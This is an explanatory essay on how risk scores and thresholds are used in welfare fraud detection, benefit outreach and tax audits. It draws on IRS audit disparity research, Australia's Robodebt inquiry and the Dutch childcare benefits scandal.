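The model is equally good in both columns, by the measure its builders would probably advertise. In the fraud search, it flags 300 dishonest people and 4,700 honest ones. If the agency suspended all 5,000, the honest ones would lose £1,000 each, or £4.7 million in total, and the agency would stop £150,000 of fraud. In the search for eligible claimants, 5,000 letters would cost £10,000, including £4,000 for 2,000 needless ones. The other 3,000 would reach people who could claim up to £3 million in total. If only one in a hundred of them claimed, they would gain £30,000, more than the cost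 of all the letters.

An agency is more likely to send flagged cases to a caseworker than to suspend them all at once, which changes w. With 4,700 wasted checks at £50 each, staff time alone costs £235,000, more than the fraud is worth. The checks would pay for themselves if each fraud cost more. The new overpayments DWP recorded for Universal Credit claimants in 2024-25 averaged £1,350, and at that figure the 300 cases are worth £405,000. The break-even value of w is then about £86 per honest person. Staff time takes up £50 of that, leaving £36 for the claimant's trouble, which would cover little of the loss if the claimant had to take a day off work to find bank statements.

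These are averages, and the rule applies to each case separately. The agency might be right about 30% of the people at the top of the list and 3% of those near the 5,000th place, in which case it should stop well before 5,000. It could never flag 5,000 people with a precision of 0.67, because there are only 2,000 frauds to find. Even a model that found all of them would have to stop at 3,000 flags.

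The rule also assumes that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance, which is often untrue. When fraud is rare, developers commonly train a model on a sample rebalanced to contain, say, equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting the scores to reflect the real fraud rate. If a model trained on a half-and-half sample gives Ruth 0.7, and 2% of real claims are fraudulent, the chance that she is committing fraud is about 4.5%. A caseworker who reads the raw score as a probability would think she is probably guilty.

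In the outreach column, the threshold for sending a letter is 0.002, far below the 20% of people on the list who are eligible. The cheapest option is therefore to write to all 100,000. This would cost £200,000, most of it spent on letters to ineligible people, and would reach all 20,000 eligible people, including the 17,000 the model missed. An agency that can afford the postage doesn't need a model for this, but it does need one when each contact uses up something scarce, such as an adviser's time.

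### What the model learns from

The natural label (the recorded outcome a model learns from) for a fraud model is confirmed fraud, but investigators can confirm fraud only among people they have checked. Imagine two groups of 10,000 claimants, each with fraud in 2% of cases. Investigators have checked 2,000 people in one group and found 40 frauds, and checked 500 in the other and found 10. If the developers treat everyone else as honest, they will calculate a fraud rate of 0.4% in the first group and 0.1% in the second. The model will rate members of the first group as four times as risky, and the agency will check that group again.

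In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) call this the selective labels problem. They got around it by using the nearly 72,000 audits that the IRS carried out on randomly selected tax returns between 2010 and 2014. Because the selection was random, the results include kinds of people whom auditors would not normally have suspected. DWP's random samples of benefit claims could serve the same purpose, though random checks mostly burden people who have done little or nothing wrong.

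The label can be wrong even for people the agency did check. The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that the IRS judged its audits of tax credits by their "no-change rate", the share that ended without altering the tax bill, and aimed to keep it low. But if a taxpayer didn't reply, or sent too little evidence, the IRS disallowed the claim and counted the audit as a change. People may fail to reply because they have moved, can't understand the letter, or no longer have the documents. IRS officials told GAO that, according to the agency's own research, Black taxpayers are more likely than others not to respond. Since the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it could end up selecting the kinds of people who don't answer letters and counting their audits as successful. GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the rate without these cases, and by January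 2025 the IRS planned to do so.

Outreach has a similar problem. People who already receive Pension Credit include most of those entitled to large sums but relatively few of those entitled to small ones. If developers label recipients as eligible and everyone else as ineligible, the model learns to pass over people like the eligible pensioners who never applied, who are the people the agency wants to reach. A better label would come from applying the benefit's rules to people's records, as DWP's analysts did, or from fully assessing a random sample of non-claimants.

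Elzayn and colleagues cite a parallel from American health care, where developers trained an algorithm to predict how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were. Earlier researchers linked that choice to racial disparities. Spending is related to illness, as claiming is to eligibility, but some groups get less care for the same illness.

### Changing the target of tax audits

Researchers can test the effect of a model's target by keeping the data fixed and changing only what the model predicts, as Elzayn and colleagues did for audits of people who claim the EITC. The IRS does not record race, so they used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black, and checked the method against North Carolina voter records, in which people report their own race. Across 148 million returns for 2014, they estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between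 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Most of it arose because the IRS audited Black EITC claimants at a higher rate than other claimants.

The selection process is largely automated and doesn't use race as an input. The researchers suspected that the racial disparity came from the type of error the process looks for. A claimant can underpay tax by hiding income or by claiming credits they don't qualify for, often because a child does not meet the rules. Official documents describe the main selection program for EITC returns as a search for wrongly claimed credits. The researchers used random audits of EITC claimants to train two models on the same information. One predicted the dollars of credits overclaimed, and the other predicted total tax underreported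 from any source. They then simulated auditing the 1.45% of claimants with the highest predictions from each model, matching the real audit rate.

| How returns are selected | Black EITC claimants audited | Other EITC claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulation: largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulation: largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |

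The model built to find credit overclaims nearly reproduced the real disparity. The model built to find all underreported tax reversed it, and also found more underreporting per audit, an average of $10,164 against $5,952. The two models selected returns with different mistakes. Among returns chosen for credit overclaims, 33% had a wrongly claimed dependant, a mistake that is more common among Black claimants. The researchers think this may be partly because of lower marriage rates, combined with rules that stop an unmarried partner from claiming a child they help to support. Among returns chosen for total underreporting, 84% had hidden business income. The people who hide the most have fairly high earnings but report so little that they appear to qualify for the EITC, and they are disproportionately not Black.

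The change would make audits more expensive. An EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 to audit, against $23 for others, and such returns would rise from 3% to 93% of those audited. On these averages, each audit would cost around $310 more and find around $4,200 more. The gain would exceed the added cost even if the estimates were well off, although it counts the money auditors identified, before appeals and unpaid debts. With a fixed number of trained auditors, the IRS would probably have to do fewer EITC audits for a time.

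Changing the target would not make audit rates equal either. In the simulation, the IRS would audit other claimants at almost four times the rate of Black claimants. The target also explains only part of the actual gap. If the IRS knew the exact size of every overclaimed credit and audited the largest, the gap would be about 1.1 percentage points, but the actual gap is nearly 2. The rest seems to come partly from prediction errors that fall unevenly. For instance, birth records are more likely to lack the father's details for children whom Black taxpayers claim, so the IRS finds it harder to confirm that those taxpayers' claims are genuine.

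Black and colleagues changed the target in another way, across taxpayers of all incomes. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to select 1.125 million audits. One version predicted the probability that someone had underreported their tax by more than $200. Its audits raised $3.05 billion without targeting the richest fifth of taxpayers, and 3.5% of the audits fell on compliant people. The other version predicted the amount underreported. Its audits raised $10.22 billion and shifted towards people on high incomes, but 23.3% of them fell on compliant people.

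The version that targeted larger sums would audit about 220,000 more compliant people and raise about $6.75 billion more after the IRS's costs, or roughly $30,000 for each additional compliant person audited. Many people would accept that trade because the extra audits would fall mainly on the better off. They might decide differently about a model for welfare fraud, where the sums are smaller and the people poorer. The researchers also tried adding fairness constraints, such as equal audit rates for every income band, to the first version. All the standard constraints reduced revenue, two of them by more than three-quarters, and none matched audits to the real pattern of underreporting as well as targeting larger sums did.

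The IRS chose to put credit overclaims ahead of other underpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require this. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says that outside pressure to crack down on overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set the audit algorithms. The budget rules and error rates that shape DWP's work would create the same kind of pressure.

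The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023 and then cut the number of EITC audits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspectorate that oversees the IRS, describes a new scoring model and two pilots. One pilot, which began in August 2024, selects returns with business expenses to test whether auditing more complex returns would raise more money and reduce the disparity. TIGTA found that the IRS had still not set measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

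### More caseworkers or a better model

When the aim is to find people who need help, the agency also has to decide how much to spend on prediction and how much on staff to follow it up. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) examined this choice in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, using records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long each person would stay out of work, using people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The aim was to find the roughly 15% who would be unemployed for more than a year.

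The model explained about 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. If the employment office interviewed the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment, it would reach 28% of those who would be unemployed for a year or more. Interviewing 25% would reach 56% of them. To reach three-quarters, the office would have to interview about 40% of jobseekers. With a perfect model, it could reach everyone at risk by interviewing about 15%.

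The researchers then compared two ways of improving on this. They defined a prediction-access ratio:

ratio = (gain from interviewing more people) ÷ (gain from predicting better)

The ratio divides the gain from interviewing more jobseekers by the gain from improving the model, where each gain is the increase in the share of at-risk people found. The two steps are the same size, for example interviewing ten more percentage points of jobseekers and explaining ten more points of variation. If the ratio is 2, more interviews are the better purchase unless they cost more than twice as much as improving the model.

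In a simplified mathematical model and in the German data, the ratio was above 1 over most of the range in which agencies work, meaning that extra capacity helped more than better prediction. Extra capacity was especially valuable when the office could see only a small fraction of the people at risk. Better prediction helped more when the predictive model explained almost nothing, because even a little information was a great improvement on picking at random. It also helped more when the model explained nearly everything and the office already had about as many interviews as there were people at risk, so that only the last few mistakes remained. The researchers also tried a simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. Depending on the number of interviews, it found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model did. An office might do better to use the simple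 tree and spend the savings on more interviews.

This conclusion assumes that a false positive does no harm. In the threshold rule, w is then zero, so the threshold is also zero and the office should interview everyone it has time for. That is a fair approximation when a wrong flag leads only to an unnecessary conversation with an adviser, but it fails for fraud. With more investigators, the agency would go further down its list, to people who are less and less likely to have done anything wrong, and it would have to weigh each wrongful accusation against the extra frauds found. The advice to expand capacity before refining the model therefore suits outreach but could be harmful for sanctions.

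The answer can also change with the measure of success, even when nobody is accused of anything. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, used a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme of $100 cash transfers. The government could spend its budget on more transfers or on surveying more households, at $13 each, to find out who was poor. They started from a typical programme that had data on 20% of households and paid 5% of them. When they counted the number of poor households reached, the split was about right, and both kinds of spending should have risen together as the budget grew. They then kept the households and costs the same but replaced the count with a standard economic measure that gives more weight to poorer recipients. Under the version they used, a small transfer is worth about eight times as much to a household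 with half the consumption. By this measure, the same programme spent too little on data, and much of the early budget should have gone on surveys.

### Objections to pricing the harm

Many people will dislike valuing a wrongful suspension at £1,000, because they think accusing an honest person is a wrong that no amount of recovered money makes up for. The usual reply is that any threshold implies a ratio between the two costs, so an agency that refuses to name a figure still sets one implicitly. That is correct, but a critic can accept it and still hold that an agency must never do certain things on the basis of a score alone, such as stopping a family's food money before anyone has spoken to them. Such a rule limits which actions are available before any costs are compared.

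Such a limit may not even help people who commit fraud. Suppose the agency has to keep paying Ruth while a caseworker checks her claim, so that a wrong flag costs £80 in staff time and trouble instead of £1,000. With £500 at stake, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.14. The agency can look into many more suspicious claims than it could justify suspending, and honest claimants lose less.

An agency under pressure to save money could also choose a low figure for the harm and claim that the formula had settled the matter. This is hard to prevent entirely, but the agency can publish its figures and show what happens when they change. If a wrongful suspension costs between £250 and £2,000 and a missed fraud costs £500, the threshold runs from 0.33 to 0.80. For a letter, if a needless one costs between £2 and £10 and a missed person loses between £100 and £1,000, it runs from 0.002 to 0.09. The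 ranges are wide but do not overlap, so the case for treating suspension and outreach differently doesn't depend on exact figures. Fischer-Abaigar and Aiken's team recommend the same kind of test for their own calculations.

Averages raise a harder problem, because a suspension that a claimant with savings barely notices may cause another to lose their home. Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case, giving the example that approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the value of that payment. A welfare agency can easily vary m in this way because it knows the size of each award, but it usually knows much less about what a suspension would do to each household. If it varied only m, it would set the lowest thresholds for the largest awards, which often go to the families who depend on them most. A single cautious figure for everyone would probably be better.

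Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, object to ranking people for scarce help at all. They show mathematically that when an agency serves the highest-ranked category first, the relative gap between social groups can grow without limit as the budget shrinks. For example, two groups of 100 people might have 30 and 10 members in the top category. If there are 120 places, and the agency shares out those left after the top category at random, 65% of the first group and 55% of the second get help. With 40 places, the figures are 30% and 10%. Members of the second group will see that people in the first are three times as likely to be helped, even though the agency applied the same rule with both budgets.

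The counter-argument is that if people in the top category really are in greater need, giving them those 40 places does the most good, and a lottery would leave out some of the neediest. This is persuasive only to the extent that the categories measure need. If they reflect who appears in the agency's records, the ranking repeats the faults in its labels. Moon and Guha also argue that efficiency should not become a reason to accept a small budget. In the example, adding places narrows the gap without any change to the ranking.

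*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) also argues that scoring systems can lend legitimacy to cost-cutting. Its main argument is that predicting an outcome well is different from improving it. It cites a large pilot in which caseworkers received suggestions about which employment programme would suit each jobseeker, and mostly ignored them. The threshold rule can account for this if m is the loss that acting would actually prevent. If only one in twenty eligible people responds to a letter about £1,000 of unclaimed benefit, then m is £50, and the threshold rises from 0.002 to about 0.04. A letter is still worth sending to most plausible candidates. But if caseworkers have no time to open the files that a fraud model flags, the model prevents no loss, and no threshold would justify using it.

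## The Robodebt inquiry

Australia's government turned flags on welfare files into debts with very little human checking, rather than flagging only as many people as its staff could review. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Between July 2015 and November 2019 it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

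The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led it and heard 115 witnesses. Her report is more than 990 pages long. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its preface and overview.

### From a tax record to a debt

Australian law bases low-income benefits on what people earn in each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for two weeks gets help in those two weeks. Claimants declared their earnings to Centrelink, the payment service of the Department of Human Services. The tax office also gave the department the total that each person's employers had reported paying them in a financial year.

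A program compared that total with the declared earnings. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the program divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the employment period the employer had reported. Employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, so the period was often the whole year.

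The program treated a claimant as overpaid in any fortnight when this average was above the amount they could earn before losing benefit. The department then demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty that it called a "recovery fee". It took repayments out of current benefits and told former claimants to arrange a repayment plan. If they didn't respond, it could send debt collectors or seize their tax refund.

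Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half. They truthfully declare no earnings in the 13 fortnights of the claim. The employer reports A$26,000 and gives the whole year as the period, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the program calculates

debt = (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$5,850

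and the penalty adds A$585. The person owes nothing. The gap that triggered the letter was also false, because the annual total included months when they were not claiming.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many claimants' earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

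### The checks that went

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, but used the results only to choose files for review. Staff reviewed about 20,000 a year, picking those with the largest gaps between the two records and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, used legal powers to get detailed pay records from the employer. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

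In 2015 the department piloted these checks and then ran them manually. Staff still handled the cases but could raise a debt from the tax data alone if the person didn't reply. In September 2016 the department moved the process online so that most cases would need no officer. It went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year.

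The department planned to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, about 14 times the old annual rate. It expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or roughly A$1,270 per discrepancy. But its officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years, which the Commission thought had probably yielded most of the money. The remaining cases were therefore weaker, yet the department checked them less carefully than it had the strong ones.

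Haste caused other mistakes. The system sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms. Nobody had tested the screens with the people who would have to use them.

### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department had to gather evidence that a debt existed. Under the scheme, it sent people a figure and left them to disprove it, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business, and some claimants were too embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

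Replying truthfully could harm people as much as not replying. The department asked them to confirm their employer's name and annual income, and many did so because both were correct. It did not warn them that it would average the income figure and use it to raise a debt.

Officials knew that many people would not reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% got in touch. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file or to online accounts, but former claimants had often moved or stopped checking their accounts. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

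A person's failure to reply is weak evidence that they were overpaid. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people with a discrepancy were overpaid, and that 60% of both the overpaid and the others fail to reply. The 600 who don't reply then include 180 who were overpaid and 420 who were not. The chance that one of them was overpaid is 30%, the same as before the department wrote. If the department raises a debt against all 600, it acts as if the chance were 100%. American tax officials make a similar assumption when they disallow a credit because nobody answered their letter.

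People also need evidence to challenge a decision after it is made. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions, 120 of which had ended. Challengers won 1 of the 11 ended cases in which they had no access to evidence about the system, and 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it does not show that access to evidence helps challengers win. Many people with a Robodebt had lost the payslips that would have cleared them, and the department's debt notices did not explain how it had calculated the sum.

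### The savings target and the legal advice

The scheme began in the May 2015 budget as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records. As in Britain, ministers counted the savings before the work had begun. Officials could reach that figure only by handling hundreds of thousands of old cases cheaply, without staff.

Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The package also paid for federal police officers to work on welfare fraud, and ministers often mentioned the two measures together. Holmes wrote that the evidence before her showed fraud in the welfare system to be minuscule. People with irregular hours could easily misreport their pay by mistake, because their pay periods often didn't line up with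 Centrelink's fortnights.

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned against averaging, saying that the law required actual fortnightly income. A briefing that Morrison signed on 20 February 2015 included the department's view that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging or any legal risk and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Holmes found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had apparently reversed.

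In December 2016 and January 2017 newspapers ran many stories about wrong debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Holmes called this an abuse of power. The Department of Social Services obtained a new in-house legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case.

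Other institutions that might have stopped the scheme did not. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted the departments' explanations and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman against their critics. Several members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The Department of Human Services applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed and kept averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the practice was not permissible, but officials did not have it finalised.

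### Two court cases, refunds and two settlements

Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised that averaging tax data could not establish the debt, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior barrister, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone.

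On the same day, past and present claimants began a class action. The Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that the government was bound to lose part of it. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and the court approved a payment of about A$112 million in June 2021.

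The Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in 2024 to appeal against the first settlement. They argued that the documents showed officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, which could amount to the civil wrong of misfeasance in public office. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement: A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs.

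Someone who paid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. People who paid nothing, or no more than they owed, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Claimants can instead choose an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them and they became mentally ill as a result.

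About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The claimants' law firm expects to make the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start the individual payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The court also awarded A$35 million of the compensation to the company that funded the litigation. The company was contesting its share, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

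The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and both settlements, so it seems to include money the government was never entitled to. The settlements total at most A$660.5 million. The government also paid for the staff and contractors who ran the scheme, including the many it had to hire when the online system failed. Because it has refunded what it collected through averaging, it has little left to offset these costs.

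### A scheme without machine learning

The Robodebt program combined data matching with fixed arithmetic and did not learn from past cases. Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, describes the calculation as simple and says it reduced human investigation. Anyone with the employer's figure and the benefit rules could have worked out the A$5,850 on paper.

Robodebt used no machine learning, so rules requiring machine learning models to pass bias tests and explain their scores would not have applied to it, and a register that listed only machine learning would have left it out. More accurate predictions would not have made the debts lawful, because the court's declaration was about proof, and a risk score cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A good model might have helped staff under the old procedure choose which 20,000 files to open.

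Automation still mattered, because clerks could not have sent out so many wrong demands so quickly. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the Commission treated the removal of human intervention as a key factor. But people had chosen the rule, the savings target and the burden of proof, and each choice made the others more damaging. The savings target required so many cases that the department could not afford to investigate them, so it relied on claimants to supply the evidence and used an unlawful rule in place of any evidence they could not supply.

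### Underpaid people in the same records

The same match could have found people who had declared too much and so received too little. Annual tax records are better suited to that search than to the department's search for people who had declared too little. The total that employers reported for the year includes whatever the person earned while on benefit, so anyone who declared more than that total must have declared too much. Declaring less than the total does not show that someone declared too little, because they may have earned the rest before or after the claim.

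A person on benefit all year might declare A$500 a fortnight, or A$13,000 in total, when the employer reports A$10,400. If the earnings were steady, the person really earned A$400 a fortnight and, under the rule in the earlier example, lost A$1,300 of benefit. An official would still have to check, because a second employer missing from the tax data would produce the same pattern. But the department could have written to offer this person money on better evidence than it had for most of its demands for repayment.

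The Commission describes the match only as a way of finding possible overpayments, and it does not recommend that the government look for underpaid people. This does not prove that nobody looked for them. Ministers who defended the scheme in 2017 spoke of recovering taxpayers' money, although a search for underpayments would have been a good answer to the charge of unfairness. Such a search would also have increased spending in a package meant to reduce it.

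### What a public inquiry can establish

Royal commissions are good at finding out who knew what, and when. Holmes obtained more than 958,000 documents. The second settlement, which provides over four times as much compensation as the first, is some indication of their value.

She had no power to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. In July 2023 she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. According to Robertson's (2025) *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*, it thought an investigation would not add value in the public interest. The NACC then opened an investigation in April 2025 and published the results on 11 March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department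 of Human Services, intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to investigators were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence.

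Holmes also could not measure the scheme's accuracy. Nobody knows how many of the people it pursued had been overpaid, or how many of the debts it recovered were smaller than the cost of collecting them. Researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, did study error rates in the tax data, but an inadvertent mistake in the data they received limited the use of the results, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Officials could have answered much of the question by getting employers' pay records for a random sample of debts, as their predecessors had done for every doubtful file.

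Governments also tend to hold inquiries into visible harm. Robodebt's victims had letters stating a sum, which they could show to journalists and take to a tribunal. Someone who goes without a benefit for years gets no letter, so a royal commission is much less likely to investigate a system that overlooks them.

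## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's later attempt

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials themselves demanded repayment, whereas in Australia a program calculated most of the false debts. A machine learning model chose some of the families whose files the Dutch officials opened. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an overview by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, an algorithm played a "leading role" in the scandal. But the records suggest that the law did more damage than the model, because it turned small mistakes into debts of tens of thousands of euros. Amsterdam later tried to build a fair model for screening welfare applications, but abandoned the project even though it had avoided most of the tax authority's mistakes.

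### Advances first, checks later

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005. It refunds part of what working or studying parents pay a registered childcare provider. Low-income families get back up to 96% and high-income families 33.3%, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). A division of the tax authority, here called the benefits office, pays the benefit and collects any repayments.

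Parents could apply for childcare they had only just started using or had not used yet, so the office paid an advance based on the income and hours they expected. It had eight weeks to pay and usually checked claims much later. After the year ended, it worked out what each family had been entitled to and reclaimed any excess. Politicians deliberately chose to pay first and check later, which spared parents a long wait for money they needed to pay the nursery.

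It also made debts routine. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the office pays 96% of it, or €11,520. If a pay rise cuts their rate to 90%, they owe €720 at the end of the year without having made a mistake.

Paying first also attracted criminals. In the "Bulgarian fraud", a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them and claimed benefits in their names. The Bulgarians received some cash and went home. Politicians had been pressing the benefits office since 2011 to concentrate on fraud, and this case increased the pressure. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. Like Robodebt's savings target, this requirement gave officials a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was sound.

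### How the model chose applications

In 2013 the benefits office began to use a "risk classification model". The most detailed account of it is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) completed in July 2020 after interviewing staff and inspecting the office's systems.

The model learned from past applications that the office had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored new applications from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. The score combined a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Each month the model ranked new applications and changes to existing ones, and caseworkers received the 100 with the highest scores. The office also told investigators that in principle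 it checked everything above 0.8 and then added the highest scores below that, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed 100 a month.

A high score could delay a payment while a caseworker examined the application, often asking the parents for documents. If the caseworker was satisfied, the office paid the benefit with any arrears. But caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced the score, so it did not help them decide what to ask about. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

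One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Being foreign raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score on its own. The office said it had used the indicator since 2013, but investigators could confirm its use only from March 2016, because the office had not documented the model's earlier training.

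Citizenship was a poor guide to entitlement. Foreigners can receive the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, which for most EU citizens means registering with a municipality and for many others means holding a residence permit. The model had no indicator for either condition. The regulator pointed out that the office could have combined the two into one indicator that was more relevant to entitlement and depended less on nationality.

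The office had included citizenship based on the results of its earlier checks. If its staff had already been checking foreigners more often, the model would have reproduced their suspicions. The same labelling problem affects American tax audits. By October 2018, retraining showed that citizenship no longer helped predict errors, and the office removed it. In July 2017, while the model still used citizenship, the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits office conceded that the tax authority's answers had been wrong or incomplete.

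The director said the model was meant to catch errors early, so that parents would not face large repayments later. That is a sensible aim for a system that pays benefits in advance, and phoning parents to correct wrong figures would have served it well.

### One missing signature

The office applied the law so strictly that if a check found a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the cost, the office could reclaim all the benefit the family had received and stop further payments.

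In the example above, the parents' own share is €480. If they paid only €380 of it, a proportionate rule would reduce their benefit by €96, which is 96% of the missing €100. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would owe €11,520. A high-income family with the same childcare bill and the same lapse would owe about €4,000. The poorest families owed the most because they had received the most help.

Caseworkers could also mark parents as fraudsters, however small the error. If those parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the office added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking whether it was true. This finding barred them from repaying in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the office used the €3,000 limit only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. Both families in the example would have owed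 more than that. A parent who had underpaid the nursery by €100 could therefore have to repay €11,520 at once.

The Council of State, the highest court for disputes over these benefits, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could reduce a benefit in proportion to what parents had failed to pay.

A more accurate model would not have saved these families. The model was trained to detect incorrect applications, not fraudulent ones, so even a perfect version would have flagged parents to caseworkers over a missing signature. The threshold rule depends on the assumption that acting on a correct flag is right, but in this case acting on one was often wrong.

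### Fraud hunts by hand

The benefits office also looked for organised fraud without relying on the model. From 2013 a joint team within the tax authority, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, pursued those suspected of arranging false claims, often childcare agencies, and then examined the parents who used those agencies. It acted on tips from the police, health services and other tax departments. The team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores, but the tax authority says it did not choose cases that way.

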